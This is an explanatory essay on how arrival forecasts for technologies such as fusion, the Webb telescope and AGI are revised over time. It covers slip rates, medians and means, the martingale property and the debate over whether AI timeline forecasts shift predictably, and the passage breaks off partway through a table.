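# How forecasts of a technology's arrival change over time, and what the changes predict about AI

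## Arrival forecasts and how their revisions are measured

An arrival forecast states when a defined technology will exist, such as a fusion plant that feeds the grid, a car that needs no human driver, or a quantum computer that breaks a particular code. Engineers, officials, investors and academics regularly make and revise such forecasts. For most of fusion's history, forecasts have put it decades away. But forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work, moved from mid-century toward the near term within about five years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. People who argue about what that change means often cite older technologies as precedents. These comparisons only work if everyone measures the same thing,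 which often isn't the case.

### One forecast, several dates

A forecaster who is unsure when something will arrive assigns a probability to each year, and any single date summarizes those probabilities. Suppose that in 2026 someone gives the following invented forecast for a new machine.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
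| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| 2030 | 15% | 55% |
| 2032 | 15% | 70% |
| 2036 | 10% | 80% |
| 2046 | 10% | 90% |
| 2076 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028, even though the forecaster sees a 75% chance that the machine won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives the machine a 50% chance of having arrived, is 2030. The mean, calculated by multiplying each year by its probability and adding the results, is about 2036. The three differ because the machine can be only a little early but can be very late. The 2076 row alone accounts for five of the ten years between 2026 and the mean.

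If "2076" is replaced with "never", the mean becomes infinite or undefined. *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline?*, a 2026 note on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about casual talk of "two-year timelines". Averaging only the cases in which the machine does arrive gives 2032, but this leaves out the forecaster's doubt about whether it ever will. The median stays at 2030. Surveys and forecasting sites mostly report medians, and the median is the safest single number for tracking revisions.

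Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for early dates. Kokotajlo gave 2028 as the most likely year for AI's arrival, but only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range extended past 2050. Ord adds that academics may hope readers take a named year as a median, but that most people take it as the date when they can start complaining that the technology hasn't arrived.

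If a newspaper prints 2028 from the table one year and 2030 from the same table the next, its readers will think the forecast has slipped by two years, even though the forecaster has changed nothing. Something similar happened to Kokotajlo. His group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. About nine months later, the press reported that he had pushed back his timeline, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected that several outlets had compared its old modal year with a new model's output at median settings. Those settings were also those of a colleague, Eli Lifland, whose dates are later than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so the outlets were right that his forecast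 had become later.

The wording of a question can shift a forecast date as much as a change of mind can. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which went to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asks half its respondents for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. It asks the other half for the chance that the milestone arrives within each of three stated numbers of years. Analysts fit a distribution to each respondent's three answers, then pool the distributions. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw 2023 answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who named years typically put the 50% point 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities typically reached 50% only at 40 years.

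That 20-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which Sarma and colleagues cite as one sign of a changing consensus. The organisers used both wordings in both years, so the difference in wording doesn't explain the shift. But comparing answers to one wording in one year with answers to the other wording in another year would show a change even if nobody had revised their forecast. Definitions matter even more. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines able to take over every task was 2047, while the median for every occupation was 2116. Adamczewski advises reporting two points, such as the 20% and 80% dates, and never the 50% year alone.

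### Years away, and the slip rate

The years-away figure is the forecast date minus the date on which someone made the forecast. It is the number in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. The slip rate is the number of years that the forecast date moves per calendar year:

slip rate = (new forecast date − old forecast date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

A rate of 0 means that the forecast date doesn't change. At a rate of 1, the technology stays the same number of years away. A negative rate means that the date is moving earlier.

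If a forecaster predicts in 2020 that a technology will arrive in 2040, and in 2030 that it will arrive in 2045, the date has moved five years in ten, a slip rate of 0.5. Over the same period, the years-away figure has dropped from 20 to 15. A supporter can therefore correctly say that the technology is nearer than it was, and a sceptic that it is later than first forecast.

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected remarks from 45 publications and concluded that fusion had been 28.3 years away twenty years earlier and was now 17.8 years away, which they called progress. But those figures imply arrival dates of roughly 2031 and 2041, so the expected arrival slipped by about ten years over twenty years, almost exactly as in the invented case.

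If a slip rate below 1 held steady, dividing the current years-away figure by one minus the slip rate would give the number of years until the technology arrives. In the invented case that is 15 ÷ 0.5, or 30 years after 2030, so the technology would arrive in 2060 rather than 2045. But slip rates can change, as the James Webb Space Telescope's did. In 1997 its planned launch year was 2007, and by June 2018 it was 2021. That is 14 years of delay in 21 years, a slip rate of two thirds. The web comic xkcd extended the trend to a launch in late 2026, as explain xkcd's *2014* recounts with the table of dates behind the drawing. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021. After 2018 the slip rate had fallen to about 0.2, presumably because the telescope was nearly finished by then.

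Project managers use the same kind of plot to track delays. SAP's *Milestone Trend Analysis (MTA)* describes plotting each planned date against the date of the report that gave it. A flat curve means the project is on plan, and a rising one means it is delayed. The slope of the curve is the slip rate. It describes past slippage, and extending it forward assumes that the slippage will continue at the same rate.

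### Bias, trend and reaction

Forecasts are biased if they err in one direction on average across many known outcomes. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, studied British fund managers who forecast inflation for seven different Decembers, making monthly forecasts of each for about two years. In six of the seven cases, the forecasts were above actual inflation. The economists warn that no single case proves anything, because one late shock can make every forecast of an event wrong in the same direction. A thousand forecasts of fusion's arrival still concern only one event, so a test for bias needs forecasts of many technologies.

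Measuring a forecast's error also requires the technology to have arrived, and scoring only those that have can mislead. Suppose forecasters in 2000 expected ten technologies to arrive in 2020, but five arrive in 2015 and the other five in 2035. A historian who scores only the finished cases in 2025 would conclude that the forecasters were five years too pessimistic, when over all ten they were five years too optimistic on average. Counting each missing technology as at least five years late reduces this bias, but it only shows that the average arrival was no earlier than forecast, not that it was five years late.

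For a single technology that hasn't arrived, the distortion is in the opposite direction, because the only forecasts anyone can mark wrong are those whose dates have passed, all of which were too early. A forecast of 2070 may be just as bad, but nobody can tell yet. This problem is severe in AGI forecasting, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

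A trend in revisions is a pattern in which one revision makes another in the same direction more likely. If a forecaster's date has moved from 2050 to 2045 to 2041, and an onlooker can predict that it will move next to about 2037, the forecaster could have predicted this too and should already have made the change. Bakhshi and colleagues explain this in terms of errors. The forecast matches the outcome once the outcome is known, so today's error is the sum of all the revisions still to come, and if a revision is predictable, so is part of that error. The general rule, called the martingale property, is that a rational forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities that forecaster expects to hold later. Good forecasts should therefore move toward the outcome irregularly, and smooth movement suggests that the forecaster could have done better.

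The standard test, from Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), is whether each revision correlates with the ones before it. Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. However, Bakhshi and colleagues found no clear sign of this correlation in the fund managers' forecasts of economic quantities, and neither study covered forecasts of a technology's arrival.

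This test can be run without waiting for the outcome, but it needs a fixed target and a series of dated forecasts from the same source. A question such as "how likely is this within ten years?" isn't enough by itself, because the target date moves each time someone asks it. Most technologies also have only a handful of usable revisions. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that pooling revisions across several events makes the test more powerful when each event has few forecasts. For technologies, that would mean pooling forecasts about fusion with those about quantum computers, for example, which is defensible if forecasters err in similar ways about both.

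Reaction is how forecasts change after a demonstration, a public event that shows a system doing something it had not done before. Forecasters underreact if they revise their forecasts less than the new evidence warrants and overreact if they revise them more. Nobody can directly observe how much revision the evidence warranted, so the practical check is to look at later revisions. Further revisions in the same direction suggest that the first was too small, and a reversal suggests that it was too large, although fresh news can produce either. The check requires forecasts from the same people shortly before the event, shortly after it, and several more times after that.

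An event's timing alone is weak evidence that it changed expectations, because with enough events to choose from, some event will fall near any turning point. Takeda and colleagues note that expectations for fusion changed direction around the time of successful experiments in the late 1990s, and again around 2010, when large public programmes reached milestones and private companies appeared. They concede that their data can't separate the causes.

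### Which records deserve the most weight

The best evidence comes from asking the same person the same question again, because a new date then has to be a change of mind. The AI Futures Project has published such a series for Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel released its first results in November 2025. Even series like these have weaknesses. Kokotajlo's "2070" for 2018 is a median guessed later from a 30% chance by 2040. Lifland writes of the shift to 2038 he reported in January 2024, "I forget exactly why I updated".

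The next method is to ask new samples of people the same question, as in the surveys of AI researchers. A shift in the answers can mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers replied. Large samples help, as long as the kind of person who answers stays roughly the same.

Forecasts from a changing crowd are harder to interpret. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people join, leave and update when they like, and nobody draws a sample. Ord cites a drop there from about 50 years to AGI to about 5 within a five-year window. Turnover can't easily explain a drop that large, but it could fully explain a shift of a year or two. Because a crowd produces figures continuously, it may provide a better record than a survey for the days around a demonstration.

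Scattered quotations come last. The fusion collection of Takeda and colleagues, which they do not present as a systematic review, includes technical road maps but also the remark "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", which they record as a forecast of 50 years. They also record 50 years for a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. The number in such a joke stays the same when expert opinion changes, so a collection with many jokes will look steadier than expert opinion was. Authors also mention dates when they have a reason to, and those reasons change over the decades.

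### Forecasts, targets and scenarios

Several entries in the fusion collection are company targets, meaning dates that a developer is trying to meet. Other examples are OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which TechCentral.ie reports as an internal target, and every launch date of the Webb telescope. Developers know more about their own work than outsiders do, but they also set dates to win funding or to hurry their staff, and a target can be useful even if the people who set it expect to miss it. A string of missed targets is therefore good evidence about schedules but poor evidence about what independent forecasters believed.

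A scenario gives a date that applies only if some condition is met. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*, one expert says that progress will be proportional to resources, and that more support from governments and investors will shorten the timeline. A date that depends on funding is wrong only if the funding arrives and the plant isn't built by then. If the funding never arrives, the forecaster has made no error, and counting the date as a miss would make the field look more optimistic than it was.

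The AI Futures Project has published several kinds of dates, which makes it easy to misquote. The year in *AI 2027* belongs to an illustrative scenario, while Kokotajlo's median of 2030 was a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries; that date is a policy goal. Treating 2027, 2030 and 2040 as successive forecasts would give a slip rate far above 1, but that rate would not measure how any forecast was revised.

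The group has not always kept these kinds of forecast separate either. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it admits that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none. From that update on, all its dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A plot of the group's forecasts over time needs a break at that point, because the new condition may account for part of any difference between the dates before and after it.

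## Three readings of AI forecasts that shorten quickly

Forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved much closer since 2020. *Broad timelines* describes a drop in the Metaculus forecast from about 50 years away to about 5. The forecast date moved about 40 years earlier in five years, a slip rate of about −8. That pace couldn't have lasted, because the forecast date would have reached the current date in about seven more months. People disagree about whether forecast dates will now move earlier or later.

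The catch-up reading is that forecasters are still behind the evidence, so their dates will keep moving closer. The slip-back reading is that impressive demonstrations have made forecasts too early, and that dates will move later once reliability, cost and deployment become the obstacles. The no-direction reading is that a good forecast already takes past revisions into account, so they don't help predict whether the next revision will be earlier or later.

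### Catch-up: forecasters are slow

This reading requires that AI progress has repeatedly beaten forecasts, and that people update on evidence gradually, so forecasts have yet to shorten as much as the existing evidence justifies. Fast progress alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who expected it has no reason to revise.

Todd (2026) makes the boldest recent statement of the first premise in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that over the previous 18 months, only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected too much progress, and only slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that AI was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021, and that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends".

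*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, is an unusually clear example of the second premise at work. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, at a 50% success rate. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave about 16 hours by December, the faster trend since 2024 gave about 43, and the pace of 2025 alone gave 54. Cotra's median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was 40, so she gave less than a one-in-five chance that the recent pace would continue.

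In February a new model measured about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so her second guess may have been an overreaction. But her explanation of her first guess supports the catch-up reading. She had relied on a rule of thumb from the long-run trend, "two doublings a year", and thought afterwards that she should have used the latest year alone. Todd also says that his early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters who do this will move their dates earlier again each year that the faster trend continues.

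A forecaster can also correct for one surprise and then be surprised again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two coding models that beat the writer's expectations. The writer treats that surprise alone as ordinary variation, but the next models also beat expectations. The writer's probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%.

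Sceptics often reply that every exponential trend eventually flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that engineers can sometimes work out where a trend must stop, as they could with airspeed records. When nobody understands the process well enough to do that, the essay proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. This is a reason to expect continued progress, but it is a reason to expect shorter forecasts only if forecasters are assuming the trend will end sooner than the rule implies.

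### Slip-back: the demonstration comes long before the product

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI for 50 years, has set out the slip-back case most fully. In his April 2025 post *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he wrote that it "takes longer than anyone thinks to get to deployment", and gave the example of his own work from 40 years earlier, which took 30 years to start becoming practical.

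By August 2026, Brooks had set out a general account in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He writes that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A gold rush often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. But software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale. For example, every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux, the free operating system, within five years of its start in 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks thinks forecasts go wrong when people see improvements every six months and expect everything else to happen as quickly.

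A reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks answered that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every technology in his examples.

He can also cite his own forecasting record. In 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, which many readers thought very pessimistic. Eight years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged them a little too optimistic overall. Most of them state that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if it happens sooner. His good score therefore shows that few of the events happened before his dates, but it is weak evidence of how close the dates were.

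In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) also says that outside events usually delay a new technology. In January 2026, for example, the rocket company Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to focus on the Moon. By this reasoning, a forecaster who leaves out such interruptions, because nobody can list them beforehand, will name dates that are too early on average.

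Others who hold this reading point to fusion, whose expected date slipped by about ten years over two decades, to Elon Musk's yearly promises of driverless cars, and to AI company leaders whose predicted dates seem to stay two or three years away. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. In January 2025 he said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. His predicted date had moved later by about a year in 18 months, but he was describing much more capable AI the second time, so this is weak evidence of slippage.

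Anthropic's later statements fit the pattern less well. Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* reports that the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and that co-founder Jack Clark confirmed roughly the same view in September. The slip rate over those six months was about 0, compared with 1 for a date that always stays two years off.

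The best recent evidence for slip-back comes from AI itself. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI presented o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasts shortened and then lengthened again, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By the end of 2025, he says, forecasts put AGI further away than they had before the reasoning models appeared.

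The obstacles this reading predicts are also visible. In July 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reported METR's rule of thumb that, of tasks at the level where AI succeeds half the time, it completes a third every time, a third sometimes and a third never. Retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so an employer still needs people for those it never does. An AI-managed café in Stockholm had spent all but $2,000 of its initial $18,000 after two months. Cost looks like a weaker obstacle. Wiblin had argued in January that AI was becoming too expensive to run, but largely withdrew this after Redwood Research found that successful AI work on METR's tasks still cost only around 3% as much as human work would.

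### No direction: the past is already in the forecast

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) says that "good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update". Bayesians revise their probabilities by the rules of probability theory, and the remark is the martingale property in everyday words. On this reading, only the present probabilities and the evidence behind them matter.

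The case is stronger because AI forecasts have changed direction twice in about three years, and anyone who extended the latest trend would have been wrong both times. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charted forecasts from Metaculus and well-known individuals of when machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of the dates moved earlier from 2023 to early 2025. During 2025, only Todd's moved earlier, while several others, including Amodei's, moved later. Between January and April 2026, every date that was revised moved earlier.

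The companion post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that these forecasts use different definitions, and that it rounds the time each forecast was made to one of four dates. The forecasters also follow the same news and often read one another, so a dozen revisions in the same direction are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent revisions would be.

Forecasters don't always move together. *Broad timelines* notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later, while the forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expects a long wait, has moved earlier. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038 in March 2026. In July, after other people's forecasts had been shortening for months, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) still gave 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than 100.

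The no-direction reading describes how forecasters should behave, but real forecasters may not. At the end of the FutureSearch post, its writer admits to feeling that they know which way the next revision will go. If that feeling is reliable, the catch-up reading correctly describes at least one forecaster.

### What each reading predicts

Counting how often dates move earlier or later isn't a fair test. The invented forecast from 2026 gave a 25% chance of arrival in 2028, a 55% chance by 2030 and a median of 2030. If 2028 passes without the machine and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining probabilities scale up, the median moves to 2032, and the chance of arrival by 2030 drops from 55% to 40%. If the machine arrives in 2028, that chance rises to 100%.

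So there is a 75% chance of a fall of 15 points and a 25% chance of a rise of 45, and these balance exactly:

0.75 × (−15) + 0.25 × 45 = 0

Even a perfectly rational forecaster will often push back the predicted date of a technology that hasn't arrived yet. A fair test of the forecaster's rationality tracks the forecast chance of arrival by a fixed year, averages the changes in that chance rather than just counting them, and includes cases in which the technology arrived.

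| Reading | Next change in the chance of arrival by a fixed year | Errors at arrival, across many technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | Upward on average, especially after an earlier rise | Most arrive before the median date |
| Slip-back | Downward on average, especially after a demonstration | Most arrive after the median date |
| No direction | Zero on average, whatever the last change was | About half arrive before the median date and half after |

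The test for bias in the last column requires many cases, including overdue ones, so the evidence has to come from other technologies and smaller AI milestones.

### Where the readings part

Supporters of catch-up see a run of revisions in one direction as a sign of error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, and the researcher Gregory Lewis have debated whether it is. In the case of Cotra's forecast, if nobody could tell in January whether the faster trend would last, a guess between the two trends was reasonable, even though it would have to shorten further if the faster trend held. Showing that the guess was a mistake would require many similar cases in which the faster trend usually lasted.

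Other technologies could supply those cases, but the answer can depend on which ones are chosen. Fusion and driverless cars favour the slip-back reading, while solar power, for which official projections rose year after year, favours the catch-up reading.

How forecasts move after demonstrations should distinguish catch-up from slip-back most clearly, but the conclusion depends on when one looks. At the end of 2025, forecasters seemed to have overreacted to the reasoning models and then corrected themselves. By April 2026, forecast dates were moving closer again. Wiblin's own date moved about a year earlier over the first half of 2026, while the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reported only slightly shorter timelines.

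The readings also differ over what AI forecasters' scores mean. Even if AI passes every test earlier than forecast, as Todd's results suggest it often has, the date of AGI also depends on how many abilities it still lacks. Ord lists "believing the current benchmark is the last one" among common mistakes, and says there may be one more layer of capability to master, or ten. Early success on milestones is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence that their AGI dates are too late.

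Finally, older technologies may be a poor comparison for AI. Most of Brooks's evidence concerns adoption, whereas the FutureSearch definition requires only that machines be able to do the work. A forecast that such machines will exist could be right even if offices took 20 years to adopt them. AI may also speed up its own development, which a fusion plant can't do. Wiblin expects some acceleration but doesn't know how much. He thinks replacing all of Anthropic's researchers with AI might multiply the rate of progress by 10 or 20, or might only double it if experiments have to wait for computing power.

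## When a run of revisions in one direction is a mistake

If AI forecasts shorten three years in a row, the run alone doesn't show that forecasters were too slow to revise them in the first year. Supporters of the catch-up reading draw that conclusion, and they may be right. But probability theory allows a good forecaster's numbers to follow more paths than people on either side of the argument tend to assume.

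### The average of tomorrow's forecasts

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a new machine will arrive by 2040, and a prototype faces a test next year. The forecaster would go to 70% if the prototype passed and to 20% if it failed, and gives it a 40% chance of passing. Today's forecast then has to be

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

A forecaster who says 30% today is contradicting their own plans for next year.

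The general version follows from the law of iterated expectations: averaging a better-informed estimate over everything one might learn gives back the present estimate. Let X be 1 if the machine arrives by 2040 and 0 if it doesn't, and let Iₜ be everything the forecaster knows at time t. The forecast is pₜ = E[X | Iₜ], the expected value of X given that knowledge. Then

E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[X | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[X | Iₜ] = pₜ

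The first step uses the definition of pₜ₊₁, and the second applies the law of iterated expectations, which holds as long as the forecaster forgets nothing between the two forecasts. The result is the martingale property. If X is instead the year of arrival, the same steps show that the mean date, if finite, is also a martingale.

The property fixes the average of future forecasts, but not how often they rise or fall, as the invented forecast from 2026 showed. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives the two-outcome version and points out that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

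### Always 30 years away

The simplest example is a technology with a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of arriving in the next year stays the same as long as it hasn't arrived. If the rate is one in 30 per year, starting in 2000, the mean wait is 30 years, so the mean arrival date is 2030.

The chance that ten years pass without an arrival is e^(−10/30), or about 0.72. A constant hazard rate has no memory, so in 2010 the mean wait is still 30 years and the mean date has moved to 2040. In the other 0.28 of cases the technology arrives during the decade, on average around 2004.7. The weighted average is still the original date:

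0.717 × 2040 + 0.283 × 2004.7 ≈ 2030

| Year, with no arrival yet | Chance of getting this far without it | Mean date | Median date | Chance of arrival by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100% | 2030 | 2021 | 63% |
| 2010 | 72% | 2040 | 2031 | 49% |
| 2020 | 51% | 2050 | 2041 | 28% |
| 2030 | 37% | 2060 | 2051 | 0% |

The forecaster's mean arrival date moves a decade later every decade, a slip rate of exactly 1, as in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Yet this forecaster has made no mistake. In 2000, there was already a 37% chance that the technology would not arrive by 2030 and that the forecaster would still be saying "30 years away".

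The median date doesn't obey the martingale property. In 2000 the median is 2020.8. By 2010 it will be 2030.8 if the technology hasn't arrived, and otherwise it will be the known arrival date, around 2004.7 on average. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 2023.4, so this perfect forecaster should expect the median to move later by more than two and a half years. A test of rationality therefore needs to use the mean date or, better, the chance of arrival by a fixed year.

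How fast a rational forecast moves later depends on how the hazard rate changes over time. In 2000, the three hypothetical forecasters below all give a mean arrival date of 2030.

| Hazard rate | Forecast in 2000 | Chance of no arrival by 2010 | Mean date in 2010 if there is none | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Equally likely at any time from 2000 to 2060 | 83% | 2035 | 0.5 |
| Constant | One in 30 each year | 72% | 2040 | 1 |
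| Falling | Chance of still waiting after t years is (30 ÷ (30 + t))² | 56% | 2050 | 2 |

The last forecast has a heavy tail, meaning that it gives very long waits a substantial probability. It suits someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is, because each year without a solution is evidence that it is hard. After t years without a solution, the mean remaining wait is 30 + t years, so it grows by a year each year. In 2010 this forecaster will probably say that a technology once 30 years away is now 40 years away. The expected revision to the arrival date is still zero, because this likely delay is offset by a 44% chance that the technology arrives in the first decade, on average around 2004.3.

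All three of these dates can only move later while nothing arrives. A mean date that moves earlier, as AI dates have, requires some other news, but that news can be lopsided too. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 sees an 80% chance that a technology will arrive in 2040 and a 20% chance that a fundamental obstacle will delay it until 2090. The mean date is 2050. If there is an obstacle, researchers have an even chance of finding it by 2010, so there is a 10% chance that the date jumps to 2090. In the other 90% of cases, the chance of a hidden obstacle falls to 11% and the mean date moves to about 2045.6. The forecaster should expect to move the date earlier, and then earlier again.

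Share prices show the same pattern during takeovers. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a company trading at $100 a share that receives an offer of $200 a share. The price jumps to about $170, then rises slowly toward $200 as the deal becomes less likely to collapse. Traders can predict the slow rise, but the gain only compensates them for the risk that the price suddenly falls back to $100.

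### Yudkowsky's charge and Lewis's reply

In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten was puzzled by a Metaculus forecast on the war in Ukraine that had fallen almost every day. He argued that by the tenth day someone should have noticed the decline and bet that it would continue, which would have ended it. He wondered whether old predictions were making the Metaculus average slow to change, but Polymarket, where people bet money on events, showed the same decline.

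A correct forecast can keep moving in one direction when the question has a deadline. Another commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* imagines a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. The market opens at 65%, drops to 61% after one roll without a zero and 57% after two, and reaches 10% before the last roll if no zero has come up. Each day until then, it has a 90% chance of falling slightly and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%.

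Yudkowsky made a more general criticism that spring, while Metaculus dates for a weak form of AGI were moving earlier. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quotes him as saying that other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", while a better reasoner jumps ahead and then follows "a random epistemic walk". He also wondered whether Metaculus would do better at forecasting what its own forecast would be in three years.

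The second remark gives a workable test. If a crowd expects its probability for a fixed event to be higher on average in three years, it should raise that probability now. It doesn't need to do so if it only thinks that a rise is more likely than a fall.

Lewis made that distinction central to his reply, *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2022). His main example, which has no deadline effect, is Metaculus's January 2022 forecast that Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who agrees with that forecast should expect the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, good news must be twice as likely as bad for the expected change to be zero. After good news, the forecaster is more confident that Macron will win and expects more good news, so a run of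 small rises is the most likely history. Lewis concludes that forecasts are equally likely to rise or fall only in special cases, mainly when the probability is near 50% or the quantity being forecast is symmetrical.

Lewis is right about the mathematics, and Yudkowsky's own essay on expected evidence supports him. But Lewis's argument justifies some runs better than others. Probabilities should usually drift toward whichever of 0% or 100% is nearer, so a steady climb from a low starting point goes against the usual pattern.

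In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% probability should think they have less than a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and less than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. To see why, suppose a forecaster starts at 5% and stops revising on first reaching 50%. Averaged over all the ways the evidence could turn out, the final forecast must still be 5%. If the chance of reaching 50% were more than a tenth, those cases alone would push the average above 5%.

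The same limit applies to arrival forecasts. At most one in ten forecasts that give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 should later rise to 50%. Carlsmith calls it a red flag when someone who started out thinking the danger unlikely grows steadily more worried. But he allows an exception for a small risk that depends on a likely condition, since the risk should grow as the condition is confirmed. If a technology has an 80% chance of existing, and a 4% chance of causing harm once it exists, the overall risk will probably rise from 3.2% to 4%. An increase of that kind is too small to explain a change from 5% to 50%.

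The best reply to Lewis is that a run of revisions in one direction can be evidence of slow updating without proving it. A commenter on his essay guessed that the observed pattern was about twice as likely if Metaculus users update slowly as if they update correctly, but admitted to making up the ratio. If the ratio is about right, someone who had put a 30% chance on slow updating should raise it to about 46%. That is a real increase, but much smaller than Yudkowsky's language suggests.

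Yudkowsky's charge is stronger when it concerns particular evidence. In the discussion under Jotto999's post, Kokotajlo defended him by arguing that Gato, a system from Google's laboratory DeepMind, only combined components published over the previous few years. If so, forecasters who revised sharply on its release were reacting to something they could already have known. A Metaculus forecaster answered that the main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. Gato showed that someone would, so its release was news to this forecaster. Which of them is right depends on what the forecasters knew and what they were unsure about, and a plot of their dates can't show that.

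Seeing a crowd move toward one's own view also doesn't prove skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd correctly gives 90%, while an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. On average nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd appears to be catching up with the forecaster. But the forecaster has a worse Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on both possible outcomes, at 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180 (lower is better). Jotto999 therefore wants anyone who claims to be ahead of Metaculus to register probabilities in advance, on enough clearly worded questions to rule out luck.

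### Testing whether forecasts move too much

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that doesn't require judging what the news was worth. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

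The proof is short. If the probability goes from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and by the martingale property the average of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero at every step, whatever news the forecaster receives.

Take a forecast that goes from 0.2 to 0.5, back to 0.3, and up to 0.6.

| Step | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) | Excess movement |
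|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
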